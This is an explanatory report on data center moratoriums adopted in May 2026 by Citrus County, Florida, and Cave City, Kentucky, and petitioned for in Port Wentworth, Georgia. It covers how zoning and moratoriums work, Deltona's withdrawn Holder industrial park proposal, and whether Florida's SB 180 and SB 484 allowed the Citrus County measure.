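# Data center moratoriums in Citrus County and Cave City, and the petition for one in Port Wentworth, May 2026

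## What happened in the three places, and what is a moratorium?

In May 2026, Citrus County, Florida, and Cave City, Kentucky, each imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers. A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on accepting, processing or approving a certain type of application, and it ends on a set date unless the government extends it. That same month, residents of Port Wentworth, Georgia, near Savannah, petitioned their city council for one. The council's minutes list the petition under public comments and record no vote on it (City of Port Wentworth, 2026).

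Neither moratorium ended the project that people were worried about. According to WWALS, a river conservation group, Citrus County's moratorium did not cover the application that prompted it, a plan to enlarge an industrial park at Holder, and that application was still headed for a June hearing (*Citrus County Datacenter Moratorium, but application already in progress 2026-05-26*, 2026). Cave City's moratorium led to a lawsuit within three weeks. The plaintiff is Kentucky Industrial Alliance LLC (KIA), which owns more than 600 acres in the area (Wilson, *Lawsuit challenges Cave City data center moratorium*, 2026).

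| | Citrus County, Florida | Cave City, Kentucky | Port Wentworth, Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (rounded) | 154,000 | 2,400 | More than 11,000 |
| Body that acted | Board of County Commissioners | City Council | None; residents petitioned the City Council |
| Date | May 26, 2026 | May 20, 2026 (second of two votes) | May 21, 2026 (petition) |
| Vote | Unanimous | 4–1, one member absent | None |
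| What was stopped | Rezonings, building permits and other approvals for data centers on land outside city limits, for one year | Data center applications inside the city, for 12 months | Nothing |
| What prompted it | The Deltona Corporation's request to rezone about 800 acres at Holder | Draft zoning rules that would have allowed data centers in heavy industrial areas | A council vote in December 2025 to allow data centers in certain zones |
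| Status, December 2026 | Deltona withdrew in June; the year ends around May 2027 | The year ends around May 2027; KIA's two lawsuits had a court date on November 23 | No data center moratorium on record |

The scope given for Citrus County comes from the ordinance's title in the county's *Notice of Hearing on Ordinance*. FOX 13's *Citrus County Commission unanimously approves yearlong freeze on new AI data center* described the vote more narrowly, as a stop on rezonings. Tampa Bay 28's *Deltona Corporation has withdrawn its applications for land* reports the withdrawal. For Cave City, *Cave City approves second reading for data center moratorium* (Wilson, 2026) reports the vote, and *Industrial Alliance lawsuits against Cave City consolidated* (Brown, 2026) gives the court date. The moratorium that Port Wentworth's council extended in July concerned detention facilities and was not the one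 residents wanted, according to the *07.16.2026 Regular City Council Minutes* (City of Port Wentworth, 2026).

### Hyperscale data centers

A data center is a building that houses computer servers, along with the power and cooling equipment to keep them running. A hyperscale data center is a very large one, or a campus of several, that draws from tens of megawatts to more than a thousand. Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* instead defines hyperscale as 5,000 servers or more. Megawatts are the more useful measure for a county, because power demand largely determines how many power lines, backup generators and cooling units the building needs. A campus that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes.

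Companies have built data centers for decades, but AI has raised the demand for very large ones because training a big model ties up thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and the chips have to sit close together to exchange data quickly. Answering users' questions afterwards takes more of the same chips, day and night. They use far more power than ordinary servers and turn almost all of it into heat, which leads to arguments about water and noise wherever a project appears. In May 2026, Deseret News (2026) reported about 700 hyperscale and co-location centers under construction in the United States, compared with 3,000 already running. Co-location centers rent space to several companies. Plans became public that summer for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to build a $20 billion campus with 4 million square feet of floor space in Effingham County, half an hour's drive from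 downtown Savannah (Van Brimmer, 2026, *Coastal Georgia data center lockdown?*).

### Who decides what may stand on a piece of land

Local governments do most land-use regulation in the United States, under powers that come from the state. A city regulates the land inside its limits, and a county regulates the rest, which is called unincorporated land. Suppose the owner of 300 acres of pasture beside a highway, just outside a small city, has an offer from a data center developer.

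The owner would look first at the comprehensive plan, the local government's long-term plan for land use. Suppose the plan sets this stretch of highway aside for farming. The zoning must agree with the plan. Zoning is the set of rules that sorts land into legal categories, or zones, and lists what an owner may build in each. So the pasture lies in an agricultural zone, and a data center is not on the list for that zone. The owner now needs an amendment to the plan and also a rezoning, which changes the legal category of the parcel and so what may stand on it. (Deltona had applied for both at Holder.)

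The requests go to the planning commission, an appointed body that reviews land-use proposals, usually at a public hearing, and then advises the elected council or county commission. The elected body makes the decision and can reject that advice. In December 2025, Port Wentworth's council adopted its data center rules against its planning commission's recommendation, according to an update to The Current GA's *Port Wentworth panel advises against data centers* (2025). The decision often takes more than one meeting. In Cave City, an ordinance must pass two separate votes, called the first and second readings, before it becomes law.

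If the pasture were already zoned for heavy industry, the owner would need no rezoning, and the approval process would depend on how the zoning rules classify a data center there. It may be a permitted use, which the rules allow without a separate decision on whether it suits the site. In that case, staff check the drawings against the rules and issue the permits, and the neighbors may never get a hearing. Developers call this building "by right". Effingham County's ordinance allows data centers by right on heavy industrial land, and local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements with OpenAI, so residents heard of the project only when it was announced.

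The alternative is a conditional use, which needs case-by-case approval, normally after a public hearing. Some places call this a special use. Savannah's mayor, Van Johnson, has suggested that category for data centers; each proposal would then go to the planning commission and the council. A government can also use both categories. Bowling Green, Kentucky, makes data centers a conditional use in light industrial zones and a permitted use in heavy industrial ones, and in both it requires them to be at least 1,500 feet from homes, schools and hospitals, according to the Kentucky League of Cities' *Cities Vary Responses to Data Center Interest* (2026).

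Many zoning ordinances do not mention data centers because their drafters did not anticipate them. Officials then have to decide whether a building full of servers counts as a warehouse, an office, a utility or none of these, and the owner may dispute their decision. The remedy is a text amendment, which changes the wording of the zoning rules rather than the zone a parcel is in, but passing one takes time. The City of Lexington's *Data Centers in Lexington* describes a process in which the planning commission has up to 60 days from the start to send its recommendation, and the council then holds its own hearing or readings before a final vote.

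The owner of the pasture could also seek annexation by the city next door, which would bring the land inside the city's limits and under its rules. A county moratorium that covers only unincorporated land, as Citrus County's does, would then presumably no longer apply to the pasture.

### Where a moratorium comes in

A moratorium stops this process at the start, when the owner applies. While it is in effect, the planning office either does not accept the application or holds it without acting on it, so no hearing or vote follows. The pasture keeps its zoning, and the owner can still graze cattle there or build anything else the zone allows.

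How much a moratorium stops depends on the list of applications in the ordinance. The list in Milton, Georgia, covered rezonings, land disturbance permits, building permits, special and conditional use permits, business licenses, and even certificates of occupancy, which an owner needs before anyone can move in. A moratorium on rezonings alone would delay a data center on land zoned agricultural but not one on land zoned industrial, where it may already be a permitted use. Some governments also set a minimum size. The draft before Savannah's council in August 2026 targeted projects of 10 megawatts and 200,000 square feet or more, so it would not stop the smaller operators who had been looking at empty buildings in the city.

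A moratorium lapses if the government does nothing, whereas a ban, which is what headlines often call these measures, prohibits a use with no end date. Woodford County became the first Kentucky county to adopt a ban, in September 2026 (Niemeyer, 2026, *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center*). A moratorium may also end early. Clay County, Florida, wrote its ordinance to last 12 months or until the county's new rules take effect (copy in Putnam County, 2026). Governments can also extend a moratorium. Lexington's council passed one in June 2026 and voted in October to extend it until October 2027.

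When a council refuses the pasture owner's rezoning, it decides on one proposal for one site, and the farmer across the road can still apply the next morning and get a hearing. Under a moratorium, the council delays good and bad proposals alike without judging any site. New zoning rules set indefinitely, for every owner, where a data center may go and on what terms. Rincon, a town in Effingham County, adopted such rules in March 2026 and confined data centers to industrial areas of at least 200 acres, according to The Current GA's *The Tide* (2026). In principle, a moratorium delays projects until rules of that kind are in place.

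### Why stop applications before writing the rules

A moratorium keeps developers from filing under the old rules while the local government writes new ones. Drafting a text amendment and taking it through the planning commission and the council can take months, all of it in public, so a developer who follows the agendas can see stricter rules coming and file first. Depending on the state, an owner who has applied, or has spent heavily in reliance on the existing rules, may gain a vested right, which is a protected right to finish the project under the rules in force at the time. The new rules would then not apply to the project that prompted them. Something close to that happened in Columbia County, Georgia, where a new data center ordinance would not affect a project proposed at Appling because the project came first, according to The Augusta Press' *Columbia County commissioners approve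 creation of data center ordinance*.

A moratorium closes that window if the government acts early enough. The usual legal phrase is that it preserves the status quo. A draft county ordinance from July 2026, which WWALS (2026) posted, uses that phrase and cites *Tahoe-Sierra*, a 2002 case in which the US Supreme Court held that a temporary moratorium does not automatically require a government to compensate landowners. But a moratorium has little effect on an application that has already been filed. The Holder application had reached the planning commission in March, well before Citrus County voted, and KIA contends that it filed its plan in Cave City in time for the old rules to apply.

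The Kentucky League of Cities considers it "vital" that cities have this power when a land use arrives that nobody foresaw. The league is not neutral, since it is helping to pay for Cave City's defense, and its own account includes a counterexample in Bowling Green, which adopted strict rules without a moratorium. So the case for a moratorium is strongest where the rules do not exist yet and a developer could apply at any time. It is weaker if a workable draft is ready for a vote, and weaker still if the government then doesn't use the time. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a moratorium works only if officials spend it gathering data and getting companies, legislators and residents to share information. Citrus County at least planned to use the period to work on land development regulations for data centers, according to Tampa Bay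 28's *Citrus County moves toward data center pause as concerns grow*.

### How common moratoriums were in spring 2026

By May 2026 dozens of local governments had adopted data center moratoriums, most of them within the previous year or so. Deseret News put the number of jurisdictions with an active moratorium at 69 in April, mostly for six to 12 months, citing the U.S. Data Center Moratorium Tracker, which the technology hedge fund Interconnected Capital runs. That figure is probably too high. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* used the same tracker but counted 50 active moratoriums and four permanent bans, and found that other entries were proposals, early discussions or expired measures. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cited a separate count of more than 54 adopted moratoriums by Good Jobs First, a group that monitors business subsidies.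 A fair estimate is between 50 and 70, in a country with more than 20,000 cities and counties. *Moratorium Nation*, an inventory of these measures, shows a handful aimed at cryptocurrency mining in Washington State in 2018, almost no others until 2023, and then a sharp rise through 2025 and early 2026. Roughly 20 Michigan communities had a moratorium by late April, according to News From The States, while WWALS had not heard of any in Florida before Citrus County's. Cheyenne, Wyoming, held a lengthy public hearing that April on a one-year moratorium and decided against it.

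## What was proposed at Holder, and what did Citrus County stop?

Holder, a rural community in northern Citrus County, Florida, has an industrial park near the junction of US 41 and North Lecanto Highway. The Deltona Corporation, a Florida real estate and home development company, already had 557 acres there with industrial zoning. It wanted the county to add about 800 more to the south and east.

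Sources disagree on the acreage. The best figures come from the planning commission's packet for its March hearing, which WWALS posted. It lists 557.4 acres in the existing park and 798.6 in the addition, for a total of 1,356. The local news site 352Today (2026) described a rezoning of more than 1,300 acres from residential to heavy industrial use, but that total includes the existing park, which was already industrial. A figure of 813 acres has also circulated online as the size of the enlarged park, but the existing park and the addition total far more than that. The land that would change category may have shrunk slightly by June. Govly's *Planning and Development Commission Board* (2026), a machine-written summary of that month's hearing, puts it at about 777 acres, perhaps because Deltona had revised its application in May.

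Much of the addition was poor building land. Miners had left deep pits in it, and some of it lies in a floodplain. Paul Gibbs, a landscape architect on Deltona's team, told the planning commission that roughly 500 acres were prime for development, according to Citizen Portal's *Deltona seeks to add roughly 800 acres to Holder Industrial Park* (2026), another machine-written summary. About 39 parcels bordered the site, with some 20 mobile homes and seven single-family houses among them. Deltona first offered a 75-foot strip of natural vegetation between the park and these neighbors, and was willing to go to 100 feet when county staff asked for it. The Engstrom family, whose 20 acres sit in the middle of the parcels that Deltona wanted rezoned, thought 100 feet was nowhere near enough. (Bowling Green's rules would have required 1,500.)

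### What Deltona asked for

Deltona filed two applications and needed the county to approve both before it could develop the added land. The first was for a plan amendment that would change the land's designation from residential to heavy industrial on the county's long-range map. The amendment would also change the sub-area text, the part of the plan that governs the park, to allow a wider range of industrial uses, including data centers. The second was for the matching rezoning.

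The sub-area text would also have given neighbors some protection. Deltona's version would have kept mining and certain other heavy uses out of the addition, according to Citizen Portal's *Developer seeks approval for roughly 800‑acre expansion of Holder Industrial Park* (2026). It would also have limited data centers to closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid instead of evaporating it. Because a restriction in the plan binds later buyers of the land, it protects neighbors much better than a consultant's assurance at a hearing.

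The applications named no company that intended to build a data center. "There is no named applicant," said Victor Liotta, Deltona's economic consultant, so he based his forecast of $105 million in property taxes over ten years on a model of typical industrial tenants. In March, Deltona's team presented a data center as one possibility among several. By June, the revised maps marked out a "Data Center Use Area" of between 675 and 777 acres, and Deltona's representatives told the planning commission that the site could attract a hyperscale data center. They also referred to nondisclosure agreements, though 352Today reported that they had secured no tenant. Residents could not tell whether no company was interested or Deltona was unable to name one that was.

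The order makes sense for a developer because land that already has its zoning, sewer line and environmental studies is easier to sell. Gibbs said that having this work done "literally saves years of time" for a business that wants to move in. The people who had to judge the request, though, had no building plans, no figure for power demand and no operator to question. Staff and Deltona both said that some of these matters, such as whether the local utilities had enough capacity, normally come up at the permit stage. But by then the land would already be heavy industrial, and if the new text made a data center a permitted use, neighbors might not get another public hearing.

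### From the first hearing to the moratorium

In February 2026, before the county held a hearing on Deltona's request, the Board of County Commissioners voted 5–0 to have staff draft guidelines for data centers covering water, noise and energy demand. Deltona's applications carry 2025 file numbers, so they were older than that vote.

The planning commission took them up on March 5, the date on its agenda. Citizen Portal's *Citrus County planning commission pauses Holder Industrial Park expansion* (2026) dates the vote to March 7, and its *Citrus planning board hears hundreds of objections over Holder Industrial Park expansion* (2026) dates the meeting to March 12. Both went online on March 6, so neither date can be right.

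During more than two hours of public comment at the hearing, residents raised concerns about drought and groundwater, low-frequency noise from cooling equipment, and the loss of the area's rural character. Joe Hicks, a resident of the Citrus County community of Beverly Hills who works in data center infrastructure, objected that neither the comprehensive plan nor the county code defined "data center". He said this made the amendment too vague to satisfy Florida's planning law and would invite lawsuits. Deltona's planner, Avis Marie Craig, testified that the amendment was consistent with the county's plan. Her testimony did not fully answer his objection, since a proposal can fit a plan's general policies and still use an undefined term. Hicks's point was harder to answer than hers at the time because the county was only beginning to write its rules.

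Commissioners then voted 4–3 to continue, or postpone, the matter. Those who favored a delay wanted missing technical studies and wanted to see what the state legislature did about data centers. Those against it thought heavy industry on that scale did not belong beside long-established homes, and argued for outright denial. Deltona probably wasn't close to winning approval, since the recorded disagreement was over whether to delay the project or deny it.

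Deltona planned to wait for the legislature and base a new proposal on whatever passed, according to FOX 13's *Citrus County residents, commissioners in battle over potential data center in Holder*. Governor Ron DeSantis signed a data center bill in early May, and Deltona submitted its revised application on May 12. Hicks later complained that the revision had dropped stronger water protections the parties had discussed.

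The same day, May 12, the board voted unanimously to have staff draft a moratorium of up to 12 months. Residents had packed the meeting, some in anti-data center shirts. Tracy Landry, who lives near the site, told Tampa Bay 28 that neighbors did not know whether a data center was coming. Some people wanted a permanent moratorium, and some warned commissioners that they could lose their seats at the next election if they approved a data center. Commissioner Jeff Kinnard asked for "a good, solid ordinance" to protect residents and the environment. Board chair Diana Finegan argued that the technology was changing fast and that the county needed more time to weigh its regulations. The vote did not end Deltona's proposal, but it gave officials time to write safeguards, according to Hoodline's *Citrus County Slams Brakes on Lecanto Data Center Rush* (2026).

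The county had only told its staff to draft a moratorium, though some coverage that week suggested it had already stopped applications. The formal notice came out on May 16 and the hearing was on May 26, which gave any other developer two weeks to file under the old rules. None seems to have done so. In late June the county's spokesperson, Jamie Ang, knew of no other data center proposal under review.

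### The case against a moratorium

Dixie Hollins, a local landowner, had objected to the moratorium in a May 8 letter to the board, *Moratorium on Data Centers* (Hollins, 2026). Hollins pointed out that staff had already finished a draft data center ordinance. The planning commission was scheduled to review it line by line on May 21, and the board was due to receive it on June 22. Hollins argued that the draft should go through the normal process, with plenty of time for public comment, instead of the board imposing a moratorium before anyone had looked at the rules. Hollins thought data centers could be a good industry for the county if the standards were right.

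On that timetable, the board would have had the draft four weeks after the moratorium vote, but the draft was apparently late. Govly's *Board of County Commissioners* (2026), a summary of the June 22 meeting, mentions new requirements for asphalt and concrete plants but no data center ordinance, and Ang described that ordinance as work in progress at about the same time. Hollins was right that a draft existed, but relying on the schedule would still have been risky because a developer could have filed first.

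Jenn Pellegrino, president of the advocacy group Defend Forgotten America Action, made a broader economic argument, that a moratorium would "shut the door on billions of dollars in private investment". Her statement appears in *Citrus County Issues Moratorium on Data Centers to Consider Pros & Cons* (Costeines, 2026). She also compared the measure with the outright bans that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez favor, and gave the Fort Meade project in Polk County as an example of responsible development. The comparison with a ban is poor, because the moratorium lasts a year. Nobody had publicly offered to invest billions at Holder, either. The risk to the county was that a company looking for a site in 2026 would choose another county and not come back. That risk was real, but nobody could estimate its size without knowing whether such a company existed.

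### The vote on May 26

The board held its hearing at the courthouse in Inverness, the county seat, on the afternoon of May 26 and passed the moratorium 5–0. The speakers FOX 13 quoted were frightened and angry, and several went well beyond zoning. One asked where the electronic waste would go whenever the operator replaced equipment. Another wanted the whole thing to come to "a full stop". A local group, No Data Center Citrus, had organized half a dozen rallies against the Holder project, and residents were collecting signatures on a petition, *Protect the Nature Coast*, that cited Deltona's plan amendment by file number.

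Commissioner Rebecca Bays gave electricity as a reason, saying that an AI data center would need "more energy than we can currently have the means to provide". The other commissioners' reasons, as far as the record shows, were about time. Govly's *Board of County Commissioner* (2026) describes a board that wanted room to develop a comprehensive ordinance. A year may be enough to write the missing rules, but drafting them would not increase the power supply. If power is short, the county would need either a limit on size or some assurance from the utility.

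### What the ordinance covers

The title in Citrus County's hearing notice covers well more than the rezonings FOX 13 described. It lists construction or expansion of data center facilities, building permits and development orders for them, and rezoning of land for them. Under Florida law, a development order is a local government's decision on an application for a development permit, a category that includes building permits, rezonings, subdivisions, variances and special exceptions.

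The ordinance's title is the better guide to the measure's scope. Florida requires a county to state the subject of an ordinance clearly in its title, and Costeines also reported that the measure would reach building permits and development orders. The title did allow for changes arising from the public hearing, so the final version could have been different. But after the vote the county described the measure simply as a one-year moratorium on data centers, and nothing in the reports suggests that commissioners narrowed it.

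Deltona needed no rezoning to put up an industrial building on the old industrial park's existing 557 acres, and in March it said it was keeping its options open for a data center there. The moratorium also covers permits and construction, so it prevents Deltona or a buyer from starting one there while the county writes its rules.

Citrus County's moratorium has no minimum size. Palm Beach County's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026), a staff paper for that county's own proposed moratorium, compares ten measures in Florida and lists Citrus County's as lasting one year with no power threshold. Pasco County's applies from 2.5 megawatts, and those of Holmes and Walton counties from 50. Without a threshold, what a moratorium covers depends on how the ordinance defines a data center. A broad definition could include buildings that the crowd in Inverness had not come to talk about, such as a modest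 server building for a hospital or a phone company.

Two kinds of application seem to fall outside the ordinance. One is any application within the county's two cities, Crystal River and Inverness, because the ordinance covers only unincorporated land. The other is an amendment to the comprehensive plan, which the ordinance's title does not list, although Palm Beach County's draft names such amendments. A landowner might therefore be able to complete the first of Deltona's two steps during the year. This gap is probably small, since a plan amendment alone doesn't allow anyone to build.

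### The application that the moratorium did not reach

At the May 12 meeting, the county's attorneys explained that the moratorium would not apply to Deltona's pending rezoning request, because Deltona had filed it before commissioners began discussing a moratorium. Residents filled the chamber on May 26 to oppose the project, but the 5–0 vote that day did not affect it. The project was still due for a planning commission hearing in June and a final vote in July.

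Other counties have used cutoffs other than the filing date. Palm Beach County's draft would apply to new applications and to pending ones that the county had not yet found "sufficient", meaning complete enough to process, when the moratorium took effect. A rule like that might have covered Deltona's application. 352Today reported that the planning commission postponed the matter in March because it found the application incomplete, and that in June staff still gave incompleteness as one reason to deny it. But the rule might not have applied, since an application can pass a formal completeness check and still seem inadequate to a commission. Using the filing date is safer for a county that wants to avoid lawsuits, but it gives neighbors the least protection.

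The attorneys' answer covered only the request to rezone, and a rezoning does not by itself allow construction. If the board had approved both applications in July, Deltona or its buyer would still have needed development orders and building permits, which the moratorium stopped for data centers until about May 2027. The county could have said that the exemption ended with the rezoning. Deltona could have replied that a project exempt at the first stage should be exempt at the later ones, or that the approval had given it a vested right. The question may have mattered little in practice, because a hyperscale campus takes a long time to design and connect to the grid, and a developer without a tenant was unlikely to be ready for permits within the year.

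Deltona submitted a revised application, with changes to the maps and water commitments, on the same day that the board asked for a moratorium. An opponent could have argued that the changes made it a new application, which could not keep the original filing date. It was also not clear whether the data center ordinance, once the board adopted it, would apply to a project at Holder that had already won its zoning. No one had to answer these questions, because Deltona gave up before the board could vote.

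### The withdrawal

The planning commission's second hearing lasted almost nine hours. More than 200 residents came, and the great majority of speakers opposed the project. Staff recommended denial, saying that the applications were incomplete and that heavy industry was incompatible with an area of homes and farms. Hicks, this time taking part as an intervenor (a formal party to the case), estimated that a 777-acre data center area could hold between 1,800 and 2,700 megawatts. In March a majority of the commission had been willing to give Deltona more time, but in June the commission voted unanimously to recommend denial.

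That recommendation was advisory, and the county commissioners had the final decision on their calendar for July 14. Deltona asked them to put it off until November. They refused, 5–0, and on June 23 Deltona withdrew both applications. (352Today dates both the hearing and the refusal to June 19. The meeting records have them on June 18 and June 22, which would mean that Deltona withdrew the day after it lost the vote on a delay.)

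Deltona gave no public reason for withdrawing. *Developer withdraws Proposed Data Center Project in Citrus County, Florida* (Oladimeji, 2026) quotes the letter from Deltona's lawyers, which is a formal notice of withdrawal with the two file numbers. The county's announcement, as Tampa Bay 28 reported it, did not give a reason either. The sequence of events suggests that Deltona withdrew to avoid a formal denial. It faced a unanimous recommendation against it, and the five people who would decide had just refused it more time.

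The moratorium did not legally block Deltona's proposal, because it did not apply to it. It may have had some indirect effect. It showed Deltona that all five commissioners were uneasy about data centers, and it would have made the site harder to market to a company that wanted to start soon. But the proposal failed mainly because of the ordinary review process. Planning staff and an appointed commission found that it did not fit the site, which could have happened just as easily in a county with no moratorium.

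Espy (2026), in *Citrus County data center proposal withdrawn after resident backlash, hearings canceled*, wrote that the withdrawal ended the debate "for now". The qualification is sensible because the existing 557 acres are still zoned for industry and a $2.8 million state grant has helped pay for a sewer connection. It is uncertain whether the present zoning allows a data center there. Deltona asked for new wording to cover data centers, which suggests that the old wording did not clearly cover them, and in March the code did not define the term. A warehouse or factory could presumably be built on that land today if the park's rules allow that use.

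No new application for the site has been reported since June. If Deltona files another request to rezone the land for a data center before the moratorium ends, the exemption that protected the old request would not cover the new one, because it would be filed after May 26, 2026.

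## Did Florida law allow Citrus County to impose a moratorium?

Florida law probably allowed the moratorium on most of the county's land, but no court has decided the question. Senate Bill 180, from 2025, restricts moratoriums and stricter land-use rules in counties that the 2024 hurricanes hit, but Senate Bill 484, which Governor DeSantis signed on May 7, 2026, preserves local planning powers over large load customers. Florida law uses that term for customers whose electricity demand exceeds a set threshold. Citrus County passed its moratorium less than three weeks after the signing. Officials in other Florida counties have reached opposite conclusions about what the two laws allow.

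### What SB 180 prohibits

SB 180 was meant to speed up rebuilding after hurricanes Debby, Helene and Milton. It applies to every county in the federal disaster declarations for those storms, and to the cities in those counties. According to Busch (2026), in *Local community planning has a double standard in Florida*, the declarations covered the whole state, including Citrus County. Busch works for 1000 Friends of Florida, a nonprofit that promotes local planning and wants the law changed.

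Until October 1, 2027, section 28 of the final text of the Florida Legislature's *CS for CS for SB 180* (2025) bars a county from proposing or adopting "any moratorium on construction, reconstruction, or redevelopment of any property ...". It also bars the county from proposing or adopting "more restrictive or burdensome" amendments to its comprehensive plan or land development regulations, and from making its procedures for approving permits and development orders more burdensome. Any measure that breaks these rules is void from the start.

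As written, SB 180's moratorium clause protects only property that one of the three hurricanes damaged, so it doesn't cover a pasture that the storms left undamaged. A separate part of the law, on future hurricanes, bars counties near a storm's track from adopting a moratorium on construction "of any property", damaged or not, for a year after landfall. The drafters evidently knew how to write the clause without the damage limit, and a court would probably give weight to the difference.

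The other two prohibitions are the greater risk for Citrus County because they have no damage limit. A challenger could argue that refusing to issue any permit is the most burdensome procedure a county can adopt. The county could answer that the legislature wrote a separate clause for moratoriums, and that the damage limit in it would be pointless if the general wording already covered every moratorium. Judging by its title, the ordinance also stands alone and does not amend the land development code. The county's argument fits the text better, but at least one judge has read the general wording broadly. Circuit Judge Sandra Upchurch ruled that Palm Coast's higher impact fees, which builders pay toward public services, were a more burdensome land development regulation, according to the Palm Coast Observer's *Judge rules Palm Coast impact fee increases violate state law*. A court that counts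 a fee as a regulation might also count a halt on permits as one.

SB 180 is a bigger obstacle to the permanent rules the county wants to write. New noise limits or wider buffers could well be "more restrictive" than the existing code, and SB 180 would then bar the county from even proposing them before October 2027, about four months after the moratorium ends. SB 180 exempts changes that a private owner requests for its own land. Deltona's offer to limit data centers at Holder to closed-loop cooling might therefore have been enforceable, while the same limit in a county-written ordinance might not be.

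### What SB 484 added

SB 484 provides that local governments "shall maintain the authority" to use the planning and land-regulation powers "granted by law with respect to large load customers". The final text, the Florida Legislature's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), defines these as customers with an expected monthly peak load of 50 megawatts or more at a single location, measured as the highest average over 15 minutes. It combines the loads of companies that share a site.

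Some coverage, including FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers*, gave July 1 as the law's likely starting date. That is right for most of it. The clause on local authority, however, took effect as soon as the bill became law, as the Florida Senate's *2026 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2026) explains. It was therefore in force when Citrus County voted on May 26. (The section that defines a large load customer did not take effect until July 1. A challenger could make something of that, but the legislature had already enacted the definition, and a court would probably use it.)

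The rest of SB 484 regulates data centers directly, whatever a county does about zoning:

- **Utility costs.** Electric utilities' rates must reasonably ensure that each large load customer pays the full cost of serving it, including new power lines and generation. Other customers may not bear the risk that it fails to pay. Utilities had until October 1, 2026 to file such rates with the Florida Public Service Commission.
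- **Water permits.** A water management district may not issue a permit to a data center of 50 megawatts or more if the water use would harm the area's water resources or if local zoning and the comprehensive plan prohibit it. Every such permit needs a hearing, and the data center must use reclaimed water where that is available and feasible.
- **Confidentiality.** A company can still ask an economic development agency to keep its plans secret for 12 months. For data centers, the agency can no longer extend that for another 12.

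The rule on utility costs led to a dispute almost at once. Florida's Office of Public Counsel, which represents utility customers, argued that Duke Energy's proposed data center rates did not comply, according to WUSF's *How does a new law protect Floridians from footing data center electric bills?* (2026). The Public Service Commission makes the final decision. Alspach (2026) reported in *Hillsborough County to draft large-scale data center ban* that the water district covering Citrus County had received no permit request for a large-scale data center by August.

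The confidentiality rule is much weaker than the one the Senate first passed, which would have voided nondisclosure agreements between government agencies and data center developers and imposed fines of up to $1,000. The House removed that prohibition when it replaced the entire text in March, but the Florida Association of Counties' *Data Center Transparency and Utility Cost Protections* still describes it as part of the bill. Carlton Fields' *Florida Senate Bill 484*, a law firm's summary, wrongly describes the law as removing the 12-month secrecy period for data centers, when the law removes only the extension. Local officials may still sign the kind of agreement that Deltona's representatives mentioned at Holder. The final text also sets no minimum distance between a data center and homes or schools, so that remains a local decision.

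### Does SB 484 override SB 180?

There are several arguments that SB 484 prevails over SB 180. When statutes conflict, courts generally prefer the later one, and they prefer a specific law to a general one. SB 484 is both later and more specific. Lawmakers also knew about the problem. FOX 35 Orlando linked SB 484's clause on local authority to concern that SB 180 had unintentionally limited local control. Under SB 484, local governments should deal with the effects of data centers through plans and regulations "adopted pursuant to this chapter", which is difficult for a county that may not adopt stricter ones. The water provisions are also written as if local zoning can prohibit a data center. And the legislature made the clause on local authority effective immediately, which would have been odd if counties had to wait until October 2027 to use it.

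The case against relies on the words "maintain" and "granted by law". A county can maintain only a power it already has, and by May 2026 SB 180 had taken away the power to adopt stricter rules. SB 484 does not mention SB 180, and the clause does not begin with "notwithstanding any other law", the usual way to override an earlier statute. Courts are reluctant to find that one law has implicitly repealed part of another if both can operate, as they can here. SB 484 created statewide rules on electricity and water, and without the clause a developer could have argued that the state had also taken over decisions about where data centers go. FSU College of Law's *Local Governments Still Matter* gives roughly this explanation of the clause, and describes local powers over data centers as "subject to state and local law".

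The same legislature also failed to pass a bill that would have changed SB 180 directly. The bill, filed by SB 180's sponsor, Senator Nick DiCeglie, would have ended the statewide restrictions in July 2026 and limited future ones to hurricane rebuilding. The Senate passed it unanimously, but the House never gave it a hearing, according to Busch. It would be surprising if the House had meant to lift part of those restrictions through a clause that does not mention them.

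On the wording alone, the narrower reading is stronger, but the broader one better fits lawmakers' reasons for taking up the subject, and a judge could reasonably adopt it. Citrus County does not need to win this argument for most of its land, because SB 180's moratorium clause covers only damaged property. For a hyperscale data center on undamaged land, the county could rely on both the damage limit in SB 180 and the powers preserved in SB 484. The county's moratorium has no minimum size, so it also covers a 5-megawatt server building, but SB 484's clause applies only at 50 megawatts and above. For that smaller building, the county would have only the damage limit if the land were undamaged, and no good defense if a hurricane had damaged the site. The ordinance's title provides for severability, so a court could strike down one part and leave the rest in force.

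### What other counties and the courts have concluded

Citrus County's attorneys do not seem to have explained publicly how they dealt with SB 180. The commissioners' agenda packet for May 26, which WWALS posted, included a legislative update on the new law, SB 484.

Palm Beach County has made the clearest official argument for a moratorium. Its staff reason in a report that SB 484 came after SB 180 and puts no limits on the county's authority over large load customers, so the two laws do not conflict. The county's draft moratorium starts at 50 megawatts, as in the state's definition, and exempts any property that the three hurricanes damaged. Those two limits would make it considerably easier to defend than Citrus County's.

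Hillsborough County's attorneys took the opposite view, advising that SB 180 did not allow the five-year moratorium Commissioner Donna Cameron Cepeda wanted. In August 2026 commissioners asked staff for a draft to use when the restrictions end in October 2027, or sooner if a court strikes down SB 180, according to Business Observer's *Hillsborough latest locality to take up ban on data centers*. When Alspach asked how SB 180 prevented a moratorium, a county spokesperson referred the question to the legislature. The attorneys' advice is hard to evaluate without their reasoning. They may have relied on the general wording about burdensome rules, or they may simply have been cautious. Hillsborough could wait because its code does not list data centers as a use, so none can be built on unincorporated land unless commissioners add them.

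Before DeSantis signed SB 484, Pinellas County Commissioner Kathleen Peters wanted to prohibit data centers throughout the county but believed that SB 180 made this impossible, WUSF (2026) reported. When he signed it, the county was waiting for legal opinions on whether the new law overrode parts of SB 180. Commissioners later asked staff for a resolution stating that the existing code already excludes large-scale data centers, according to Business Observer's *Pinellas County closes the door on large-scale data centers*. Restating an existing rule does not make it stricter, so SB 180 should not apply. Citrus County's code did not define data centers either, so the county might have tried the same approach, but it would have had to show that the industrial zoning at Holder did not already allow one.

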